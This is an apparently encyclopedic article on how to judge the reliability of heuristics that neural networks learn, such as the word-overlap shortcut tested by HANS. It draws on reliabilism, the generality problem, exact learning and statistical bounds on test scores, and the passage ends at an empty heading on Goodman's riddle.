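# Criteria for the Reliability of Learned Reasoning Heuristics in AI Systems

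## Learned heuristics and how they are found in a model

A learned heuristic is a rule of inference that an AI system's neural network acquires as it adjusts to its training examples. It takes less computation than a fully correct procedure but is not equivalent to one. Learned heuristics account for much of what such systems get right and some of their stranger mistakes. A heuristic can work on thousands of cases and then fail on a new kind of input, so researchers have looked for signs that distinguish reliable heuristics from unreliable ones. The main candidates are past success, validity across different kinds of input, stability under small changes, agreement between separately trained models, and consistency of the computation inside the network.

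A heuristic differs from an algorithm that is correct on every input. Long addition is such an algorithm, because carrying the digits properly gives the right sum for any two whole numbers. Picking the number with more digits is a heuristic for deciding which of two numbers is larger. It always works for whole numbers of different lengths, but it fails for decimals such as 0.125 and 0.5, where the smaller number has more digits. A heuristic's reliability is the share of right answers it gives over a class of cases, meaning a set of inputs and their frequencies, so reliability is defined only relative to such a class.

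### Where the rules come from

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers repeatedly feed in an example, compare the output with the desired answer, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The examples come from a training distribution, which describes the kinds of input and how often each occurs. Developers often train a broad model on a huge body of general text first, then fine-tune it by training it briefly on a smaller set of examples of one task.

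Training rewards right answers on the training examples, regardless of how the network arrives at them. If a simple rule gets most of the examples right, little error remains to push the weights towards a better one. Often the simple rule relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Such a rule can look perfect until a distribution shift occurs, meaning that the inputs the model receives in use differ from those in the training distribution.

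*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy task. Each training example consists of an answer and two numbers, the first 2 less than the answer and the second 2 more. A model can get every example right either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. But if the numbers are 17 and 5, adding gives 19 and subtracting gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta) gave the adding answer on 65% of the test cases and the subtracting answer on 35%. A designer who wanted the adding rule would have got a model that was wrong about a third of the time, and nothing in the training data would have revealed this.

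### The word-overlap rule

A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The possible answers are entailment (it follows), contradiction and neutral. A very simple rule for this task is to answer entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

The rule correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". It also predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is wrong because the lawyer may not have visited the doctors, even though both sentences contain the same words.

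McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had reason to suspect that the leading systems of the day were using the word-overlap rule. The standard training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs from crowd workers. Of these, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", therefore "I care"). A network can handle these by adding another simple rule about the word "not", without giving up the word-overlap rule.

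A test set taken from MNLI could not show whether a model used the word-overlap rule, since the rule would do well there too. So McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from templates that fix the grammar of each sentence pair and leave the nouns and verbs to be filled in. They wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They did the same for two narrower versions of the rule, which brought the total to 30,000 pairs. One version accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so it accepts "The lawyer danced" as following from "The senator near the lawyer danced". The other accepts any complete grammatical unit, so it accepts "The actor slept" as following from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". A model could reject "The book read the student" just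 because books do not read, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order.

They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. These are the scores on the word-overlap pairs, in per cent. Random guessing would give 50 on HANS and 33 on MNLI.

| Model | Design | MNLI | HANS, rule gives the right answer | HANS, rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | ignores word order | 72 | 99 | 1 |
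| ESIM | processes the words in sequence | 77 | 98 | 1 |
| SPINN | follows the grammatical tree | 67 | 96 | 2 |
| BERT | transformer, the design behind today's language models | 84 | 95 | 16 |

A model that was just bad at the task would score near 50% on HANS. Scoring near zero on one half and near 100% on the other requires a systematic cause, and the word-overlap rule predicts this pattern. BERT fits the pattern less closely than the other models. It got 39% right on pairs where the premise joins two nouns with "and", and none where the hypothesis swaps subject and object, so the rule describes most, but not all, of its behaviour.

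HANS was not simply too hard, since crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of it and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about as well where the correct answer was no (77%) as where it was yes (75%), so word overlap in particular did not mislead them.

The design of the models explains part of the failure, since DA has no access to word order and could never tell who visited whom. Earlier work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, which suggests that its failure came from the training data. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, equal to about 8% of its size, and BERT then scored 100% on all three versions of the rule. Some of that success came from new heuristics, however. In one run, they left out the pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis and kept those in which it does not. BERT got every omitted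 pair wrong, probably because it had learned to answer no to any passive sentence.

Stronger models now do much better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model since overtaken by newer ones, on HANS without fine-tuning it. It scored 82% overall, against 52% for a BERT model they trained on MNLI. They do not break down the 82% by correct answer, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from word overlap. BERT trained in the ordinary way still fails as it did in 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 85% on MNLI but about 10% on the word-overlap pairs where the rule is wrong.

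Newer and larger models can still learn the rule if the training data favour it. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI, both models reached 92 to 93% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, they got more than 99% of the entailment pairs right, but only 39% and 45% of the non-entailment pairs.

Some evidence suggests that large models also use superficial cues without being fine-tuned for the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests models on MNLI after deleting all the nouns. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept between 36% and 56% of their above-chance performance, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept 72%. These figures do not measure heuristics directly, because some pairs remain answerable without their nouns and a model may have memorised others. They are consistent with the HANS results, in which newer models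 depend less on superficial cues but still use them.

### Inside the network

With a test such as HANS, researchers infer a rule from a model's answers. They can also open the network and look for the rule in its arithmetic. What they look for is a circuit, the part of a network's computation that carries out a given behaviour. A basic tool is ablation: switch off a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and see what the model can no longer do. (Whether a circuit can show that a heuristic deserves trust is a separate question.)

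Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the components that language models use to solve simple arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They tested four models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They recorded a component's output during another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", pasted it into the run on the subtraction, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the other problem's answer. The components with large effects made up the circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, they then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, and the model kept 96% of its performance. In the later layers, they could reduce the circuit further, to about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes, high for some inputs and low for others.

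One of these neurons is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range as a possible answer. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of the other numbers in the range, so it is of little use on its own. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. If one raises the score of every number ending in 8, and another raises the scores of all numbers from 140 to 165, then 158 is the only number raised by all three. It therefore gets the highest score, and the model answers correctly even though none of these neurons performs subtraction.

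Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern of this sort. They also showed that the model uses these patterns. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered its accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that the pattern covers, and by less on other problems. The loss is only partial because several rules contribute to each answer. Problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it solved, but these neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors.

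These findings are limited because the researchers identified the types of pattern by eye and counted a neuron as a match when its overlap with a pattern passed 60%. The models they chose also take in a number such as 226 as one symbol, so they are unlikely to learn to carry digit by digit. A model that receives numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic quite differently.

Comparing quantities gives a case where the heuristics are fewer and the correct rule fits on one line. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. Taking logarithms to base 10, with the metre as the common unit, the correct comparison is

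(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

and the minus sign means that 1.2 m is longer. The left bracket compares the numbers and the right bracket compares the units. Anyone who adds the two exactly will always be right. A rule that uses only one of them is a heuristic in the sense that Sasaki and colleagues define: it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. In this example the numbers favour 110 cm, the units favour 1.2 m, and the two cues almost cancel.

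The models answered well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close. This is weak evidence for a heuristic, because a model that converted the units slightly inaccurately would also make mistakes on close comparisons. Predicting which answer a model will favour, including when it is wrong, gives better evidence. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on close comparisons between metric lengths, the exact total explained 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while knowing only which number was bigger and which unit was bigger explained 76%. The total varies little among close comparisons, which helps explain the low figure; over all pairs, the figures were 69% and 82%. Sasaki and colleagues could also steer the answers by altering the parts of the network's internal state that correspond to the number difference and the unit difference, and this worked better than altering the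 parts that correspond to the converted lengths.

They do not claim to have identified the mechanism, and they allow that one model may use both exact conversion and heuristics. Their main results are also for models that answer immediately. In sample outputs they examined from a Qwen model that writes out its reasoning first, the model often converted the units explicitly, though on easy pairs it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

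### Nothing but heuristics?

Results like these have encouraged a much bolder idea, the general form of the "bag of heuristics" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network consists entirely of heuristics, a great many small rules arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer feeding the next. Anything that looks like reasoning would be the behavior of a large enough collection of these rules.

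Stated this way, the hypothesis cannot be falsified. If any simple function counts as a heuristic and the bag can be any size, then every computation breaks down into heuristics, even long addition. Its defenders reply that the substantive claim is that people will be able to understand a network once they have broken it down this way, which could turn out to be false. But that claim does not follow from the hypothesis. Logic gates are simple, yet no one can understand a processor made of billions of them gate by gate. To be refutable, the hypothesis would need limits, for instance on how many earlier rules a single rule may depend on or how many layers of rules a model may have.

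If a heuristic is defined more strictly, as a method that must be wrong somewhere, the claim has some content, but there is evidence against it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, describes a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. It works backwards from the goal, one level of the tree per layer, which is a proper algorithm for paths short enough for its layers to cover. For longer paths, it also relies on a rule of thumb that looks one step ahead. The survey also has many examples that support the claim. On some two-step questions, a model goes directly from the starting item to the final answer without representing the item in between, and performance drops nearly threefold when such direct links are removed. So a network can contain both sound procedures and shortcuts, and a correct answer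 alone is not enough to tell which of them produced it.

Finding out which heuristic a model uses takes work that most users cannot do. The four models tested in 2019 had respectable scores on MNLI, and three researchers found the word-overlap rule only because they had guessed it in advance and built thousands of sentence pairs with known answers to test for it. Someone who asks a model whether a conclusion follows from a long report has no such answer key. The answers that matter most in practice are often ones that nobody will check individually, so any confidence in them has to come from something else known about the rule that produced them.

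## What it means to call a heuristic reliable

The reliability of a heuristic h over a class of cases D can be written as a probability:

R(h, D) = P(h is right | h applies)

The reliability of a heuristic h on a distribution D is the probability that h is right on a case drawn from D, given that h applies. The definition includes this condition because many heuristics cover only a few inputs. In MNLI, for example, the word-overlap rule applies to only 0.6% of the sentence pairs, and its reliability of 89% is measured on those pairs alone.

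A heuristic's reliability depends heavily on the class of cases it is applied to. Suppose a test contains two types of sentence pair, both with complete word overlap. In this test, the word-overlap rule is always right when the hypothesis drops a phrase from the premise, as in the pair about the banker and the actor, and always wrong when the subject and object trade places, as in the pair about the doctors and the lawyer. If the test has 95 dropped phrases and 5 swaps, the rule is right on 95 of 100 cases. If it has 50 of each, the same rule is right on 50 of 100, no better than chance.

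In general, if a class of cases divides into K types, reliability is a weighted average:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here r₁ is the rule's success rate on the first type and w₁ is that type's share of the cases where the rule applies. The two tests above give 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Success rates can also lie between 0 and 1. "Because the actor slept, the judge left" implies that the actor slept, but the same sentence with "if" does not. If three quarters of the pairs built this way use "because", the rule's success rate on them is 0.75. That figure is an average over two narrower types, the "because" pairs with a rate of 1 and the "if" pairs with a rate of 0.

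### Reliabilism

Philosophers have long discussed the reliability of the ways people form beliefs. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view now known as process reliabilism. His examples of faulty processes include wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to the truth.

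On the most common reading, a process is reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant range of situations (Beddor, 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). Goldman set no exact threshold, since "justified" is a vague word, like "tall". Most reliabilists put the threshold below 100%, so a justified belief can be false. A belief can also be justified even if the person holding it cannot tell that the process behind it is reliable. Vision, for example, is reliable in the actual world but would not be in a world full of mirages, even if both worlds looked the same to the viewer. Because reliabilism does not require this awareness, it is easy to apply to a neural network, which may be unable to explain how it reached an answer.

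A high ratio of true beliefs could mean a track record, the share of right answers so far, or a propensity, the share of right answers the process would give across a range of situations, including ones that have not come up. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, adopt a propensity definition from the philosopher William Alston, under which a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce in the many kinds of situation people usually meet would be true. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, supports the propensity reading by arguing that if only the track record counted, a new coin that someone flipped once and then destroyed would count as biased, since all its flips landed on the same side.

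A learned heuristic's track record can differ greatly from its propensity to be right. If a model's past cases all involved dropped phrases, the word-overlap rule has a perfect track record, yet its propensity to be right on an even mix of dropped phrases and swaps is 50%. A track record is evidence of a propensity, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the past cases were sampled.

### Computational reliabilism

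*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends reliabilism to the algorithms that scientists use, under the name computational reliabilism. On this account, a researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time. The researcher judges this by reliability indicators, which are facts about how people designed, tested and used the algorithm. The researcher does not have to trace how the algorithm reached its output, which a common view requires but which is often impossible with a large neural network.

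Some indicators concern technical performance, such as error rates, comparison with real data, and the past successes and failures of similar methods. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses, is an example of a past failure. Other indicators concern scientific practice: whether experts in the field shaped the algorithm and whether it draws on established theory. The rest are social and come from debate and replication. When the drug-search system BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team behind the proposal largely accepted this, and the debate clarified which patients the suggestion applied to.

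Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a face classifier. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as about 95% accuracy. Strictly, AUC is the chance that the network scores a random photo from the criminal group higher than a random photo from the other group. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network's classifications, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network takes in only facial features.

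This fits poorly with his definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that is right most of the time, then a classifier that is right 95% of the time is reliable, with or without a theory of crime. A better objection concerns the cases the network is used on. About 40% of the people in the photos were in the criminal group. Suppose the network is right about 95% of each group, and someone uses it on 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have a conviction. It flags 95 of those 100 and also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the people it flags have a conviction. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold up on larger and more varied sets of photos. But if it held up and he still rejected the verdicts, his indicators would be measuring something other than reliability.

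A different problem arises in his example of a network that predicts which pneumonia patients are at high risk. The network rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate because the outcomes in the data reflected the care those patients had received. But the physicians expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. If a hospital used the low rating to give asthma patients less care, it would change the conditions that made the rating accurate.

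Durán admits that he has no general way to weigh the indicators, resolve conflicts between them or ensure that users can access them. The indicators can also mislead. In 2019, BERT relied on word overlap even though it scored well on a standard test and many researchers used and studied it. Durán could fairly count McCoy and colleagues' test as the kind of community scrutiny he has in mind, but the indicators were misleading until someone thought of that test.

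Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, addresses the objection that inferring reliability from past performance alone is "brute inductivism", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Eamon Duede. High accuracy on old data does not guarantee high accuracy on new data. He responds by assessing the whole workflow around a model. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist, but scientists can use what they know about molecules to filter or qualify its output.

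The same approach can make a poor heuristic more reliable. In the test with 95 dropped phrases and 5 swaps, suppose a separate check on word order removes 4 of the swaps and nothing else. The word-overlap rule is then right on 95 of the remaining 96 pairs. Rathkopf accepts that such workflows are possible only where people already know a lot about the subject.

### The generality problem

The best-known objection to reliabilism is that its central term has no definite meaning. Conee and Feldman give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree. Her belief seems justified, but it is hard to say which process has to be reliable. The argument goes as follows:

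1. Only a type of process can have a success rate. A single inference happens once and is either right or wrong.
2. Every inference belongs to many types. Smith is using her eyes, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window).
3. These types have different success rates. Vision is fairly reliable, but people are usually bad at classifying trees behind solid obstructions, most of which are not transparent.
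4. So whether a reliable process produced the inference depends on which type counts.
5. Without a rule for choosing the type, reliabilism has no verdict on any particular inference.

The problem carries over to learned heuristics. Suppose BERT answers, because of word overlap, that the banker near the judge saw the actor. This answer belongs to several classes of cases, each with a different accuracy. BERT gets 84% of MNLI-style questions right. The word-overlap rule is right 89% of the time where it applies in MNLI and 50% of the time in HANS, and it is always right when used on a dropped phrase. Stating the class removes the ambiguity, but someone who chooses the class after seeing the answer can make almost any heuristic look good. Conee and Feldman compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then deciding which type was suitable after each race.

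"The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" sets three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and not bring in some other standard, such as whether the evidence was good. Choosing the narrowest possible type of process fails. Suppose Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. The narrowest type covers only inferences from a leaf with exactly that look to the conclusion that the tree is an elm. If only elms have such leaves, that type of inference is always right, and Jones's numerology counts as no less reliable than an expert's knowledge.

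Lyons's solution is to identify a process by its algorithm and parameters. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and it can be a heuristic. Parameters are psychological variables, such as attention or drunkenness, that affect the processing in a lawlike way. A difference in subject matter does not by itself make two processes distinct. For example, recognising dogs and recognising cats are the same process if no brain injury could disable one without the other.

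Someone who "multiplies" by adding gets 2 × 2 right, since 2 + 2 is also 4. Lyons holds that this answer is no better justified than their answer to 3 × 5, because the same bad algorithm produced both. Similarly, if someone uses one generally good algorithm to identify all birds, their beliefs about the species it always gets wrong are as justified as their beliefs about the others.

A network that uses only the word-overlap rule produces the right answer about the banker and the wrong one about the lawyer with the same algorithm, so its success on dropped phrases does not make its answers there more trustworthy. Lyons's injury test is also easier to run on a network than on a brain, because researchers can damage a network on purpose.

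In real networks, it is harder to tell what counts as one process. At the lowest level, a network performs the same sequence of additions and multiplications on every input, so everything it does would count as one process. Psychology describes people at a higher level, but there is no agreed equivalent for networks. Switching off parts of a network does not always settle the question either. In Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, switching off one type of neuron only partly disabled the model on the problems that type covers, and somewhat worsened its performance on other problems. It is unclear whether such a model has one algorithm that adds up votes or hundreds of small ones.

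Even where Lyons's method works, it identifies only which rule is in use. He deliberately sets aside which environment should count when measuring how often the rule succeeds. The same word-overlap rule is 95% reliable on one mix of sentences and 50% reliable on another.

### The average, the worst group and every case

Requiring more than a good average is one way to rely less on the choice of mix. A worst-group standard uses a heuristic's accuracy on the type of case where it does worst, and an every-case standard requires a right answer on every input. The table extends the invented example with a second method, which keeps track of who did what but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The figures are percentages.

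| | Word-overlap rule | Method that tracks who did what |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped phrases | 100 | 90 |
| Swaps | 0 | 90 |
| Average, 95 dropped phrases to 5 swaps | 95 | 90 |
| Average, 50 to 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Worst group | 0 | 90 |
| Right in every case? | No | No |

The word-overlap rule has the better average on the first mix, but its worst-group score is far lower. The worst-group score does not depend on how common swaps are. An average is never lower than the lowest number in it, so a heuristic with a worst-group score of 90% will average at least 90% on any mix of these two types.

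However, the guarantee depends on the choice of groups. The second method might make all its mistakes on swaps with long names, in which case a finer division would reveal a group with a score near zero. If each group contains a single input, the worst-group standard becomes the every-case standard. The every-case standard therefore needs no choice of groups or frequencies, though someone still has to specify which inputs are allowed.

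### Exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that AI systems need to meet the every-case standard to reason deductively. Deduction has clear rules, so a well-formed problem has a definite set of right answers. The developers of a general-purpose system do not know which problems people will give it or how often. If the system has to do well whatever the frequencies are, it has to do well on each input, since a user might ask about only that one.

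To put this formally, let the loss ℓ(x, θ) be 1 if a model with weights θ gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss over a distribution of inputs, and exact learning aims for a low worst-case loss:

average loss: L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)]

worst-case loss: L*(θ) = the largest value of ℓ(x, θ) over all inputs x

The average loss equals 1 minus the reliability. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss that any distribution of inputs could produce. György and colleagues take the idea of exact learning from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who introduced it in 1988.

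A learner can be right on almost every input without having identified the correct rule. Consider the task of comparing two whole numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is greater than the second, and another answers yes if it is greater or equal, so the rules differ only when the numbers are the same. If each number has 20 binary digits, allowing values up to about a million, the chance that a random pair is equal is 1 in 1,048,576. For at least one of the two rules, any learner given fewer than about 524,000 random examples has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify it. Yet a learner that picks the wrong rule is still right more than 99.9999% of the time. This can happen even though every pair is equally likely to appear in training, because so few pairs distinguish the rules.

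Better teaching can help. For one standard type of learner, György and colleagues prove that a set of at most 82 well-chosen examples is enough for this task. They also trained a small language model on logic puzzles made by one method and tested it on puzzles made by another. When they trained it to write out each step of the deduction, it got 99.9% of the new puzzles right, which is far more than when it answered directly but still short of their standard.

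One objection is that nobody could confirm that a model has learned a task exactly. Checking every pair of 20-digit binary numbers takes about 1.1 trillion tests, and the number of possible problems in ordinary language is unlimited. György and colleagues reply that exactness can be a useful goal for designing training methods even when nobody can fully check it. Another objection is that ordinary training keeps improving, and many of the failures they cite, such as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on travel-planning problems, come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Their mathematics does not rely on those failures. However, the argument for requiring correct answers in every case assumes that developers know almost nothing about how people will use a system, and developers often know quite a lot.

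An inexact heuristic can also produce exact results. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, uses learned heuristics to search for proofs in a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem. The difficulty is translating problems into that language. György and colleagues cite a system that correctly translated 76% of mathematical statements from familiar kinds of problem and 46% from unfamiliar ones.

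### Exactness at inference

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) proposes a criterion for when a system can be right beyond its training data. The system's computation must be structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves the relations between them on every allowed input. If the data come from squaring, a program that multiplies a number by itself meets the criterion, but a network that has learned to approximate the squares of numbers between −3 and 3 does not.

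Their main illustration uses networks built from ReLU units, a common component. The output of such a network, plotted against its input, is a chain of straight pieces. Suppose it has to match the curve x². A straight line that meets the curve at x = a and x = b lies above it in between, by

(x − a)(b − x)

This gap is widest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4 for a piece of width h = b − a. Between 0 and 1, for example, the line has height 0.5 at the midpoint and the curve has height 0.25. Lowering the line by half of the widest gap spreads the error evenly above and below the curve and cuts the largest error to h²/8, the smallest possible for a straight line. Halving the width of the pieces divides the error by four, but it never reaches zero, however many pieces are used.

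More training data helps a network place its linear pieces better. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with at most 12 bends on x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Outside the training range, the last piece continues in a straight line. If it has the slope of the curve at x = 3, it follows 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

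The failure is specific to curves. The function |x|, which makes negative numbers positive, consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the bend at zero can learn the function and stay almost perfectly accurate far outside that range. But being able to represent the right rule is not enough. A network that could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth will not continue the pattern after training on only three, because its training data doesn't include the other bends.

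Small errors can also grow over several steps. If each of 20 steps adds an error of at most 0.0001 and passes on earlier errors unchanged, the total is at most 0.002. If each step can double the error it receives, the total can reach about 105. A step that computes its result exactly adds no error of its own in either case.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion "is not a theorem". They would abandon it if, for example, a system that relies on a learned approximation exactly matched a curved process on inputs chosen to make the system fail. They also limit the claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs, because many image classifiers instead tend towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs.

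The criterion is hard to apply to language because nobody can write down the process that determines whether one sentence follows from another. Executing a rule exactly also does not make the rule correct. A program could apply the word-overlap rule perfectly and still be wrong about the lawyer. If generalising means matching the process exactly in every case, the criterion is close to true by definition, but if it means being right often enough, an approximation may be sufficient.

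### Reliable enough for a stated use

Many uses need only an approximate answer. Someone who needs x² to within 0.01, for x between −3 and 3, can approximate the curve with 22 straight line segments. The segments are not structurally equivalent to squaring, but they always give an answer accurate enough for this purpose.

How reliable a heuristic must be depends on how many answers have to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. A heuristic that is right 99.9% of the time is fine for sorting photographs, but in a proof with 1,000 steps, it has only a 37% chance of getting every step right if errors occur independently. György and colleagues accept that ordinary training may produce models that are good enough for most practical purposes, but they argue that as people let AI systems do more on their own, even a very rare mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

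An approximate rule can be reliable outside its training data. Suppose a network has to decide whether x² is greater than 50, and it uses the line 6x − 9 to estimate x². The curve rises above 50 at about x = 7.1 and the line at about x = 9.8, so the network is wrong only between those points. If the inputs are spread evenly between 3 and 100, it is right 97% of the time, even though its estimates of x² are often wrong by thousands. But if the inputs all fall between 7.1 and 9.8, it is wrong every time.

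## What success on past cases establishes

The most common reason for trusting a heuristic is that it has worked before. The argument is short:

1. The heuristic was right on nearly all of a sample of past cases.
2. The sample represents the cases to come.
3. So the heuristic will be right on nearly all of the cases to come.

Anyone with an answer key can check premise 1 by counting. Premise 2 can fail in two ways. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, as when a fair coin lands heads eight times out of ten, or future cases may be of a different kind. Statistical methods can put an exact limit on the effect of chance, but they don't protect against a change in the kind of case.

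### What a test score can show

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently from a distribution D, and a heuristic chosen beforehand gets a share A of them right. Let R be its reliability on D. Then

P(|A − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which Hoeffding (1963) proved in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* for sums of independent quantities with limited ranges. The general formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* includes those ranges, but they drop out here because every answer counts as 1 or 0.

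For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 1,000 test cases, t = √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043. So if a heuristic gets 90% of them right, its reliability is between 85.7% and 94.3%, with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or on how well anyone understands the model, so it applies to a huge neural network as well as to a one-line rule.

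This margin assumes that the tester had only one rule in mind. If a million rules all answer by flipping a coin, each has a reliability of 50%, but the luckiest will score about 58% on 1,000 cases. The chance of at least one misleading score among M rules is at most M times the chance for a single rule, so the margin for n cases becomes √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n). For a million rules and 1,000 cases, that is 9.4 percentage points. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other numbers of rules and cases.

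| Test cases | One rule, fixed in advance | Best of 1,000 rules | Best of a million rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Training a network also selects a rule by its score, from the enormous set of rules the network could compute with some setting of its weights. A good score on the training examples may therefore be no evidence that the rule will work on new ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training images in a standard dataset random labels. Popular networks still got nearly every training label right, but they did badly on new images. So the evidence has to come from cases that developers kept out of training. That evidence is weaker if developers try many models on the same cases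 and keep the best one.

The test cases also have to be independent. Suppose 1,000 sentence pairs come from five templates, and a model gets each template either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then has only five independent cases, so the margin of error is 61 percentage points instead of 4.3.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. Over many such tests, the score would miss the true reliability by more than the margin in at most 5% of them. This does not imply that this particular heuristic's score has a 95% chance of being within the margin. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that a conclusion about the particular case requires a further step, and mentions two that statisticians have used. One is to argue that either the score is close to the true reliability or something exceptional has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility.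 The other is to adopt a policy of acting on such scores, because the policy will rarely go wrong in the long run.

Test scores are also poor evidence about rare mistakes. If a heuristic errs with probability q on each case, its chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 cases is (1 − q)^1,000, which falls to 5% when q is 0.3%. A perfect score on 1,000 cases is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million by the same standard would take about 3 million cases without an error.

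### When the distribution changes

The word-overlap rule was right on 89% of the 2,419 MNLI pairs where it applied. If those pairs are a random sample of what MNLI's crowd workers would write, Hoeffding's inequality gives that figure a margin of error of 3 points. On HANS, the same rule is right half the time. Both figures are correct, because the inequality applies only to D, the distribution that supplied the test cases. When the rule is used on cases from another distribution, R no longer measures its reliability on the cases in use.

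The weighted average from the previous section shows how much is lost. Suppose a share q of the cases in use are of kinds that the test never included, and the rest follow the test distribution. The reliability in use is then

(1 − q)R + qr

where r, the success rate on the new kinds, can be anything from 0 to 1. If R is 95% and a fifth of the cases are new, the reliability in use lies between 76% and 96%. To use even this wide range, someone has to know q, and the test scores contain no information about it.

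### Goodman's riddle

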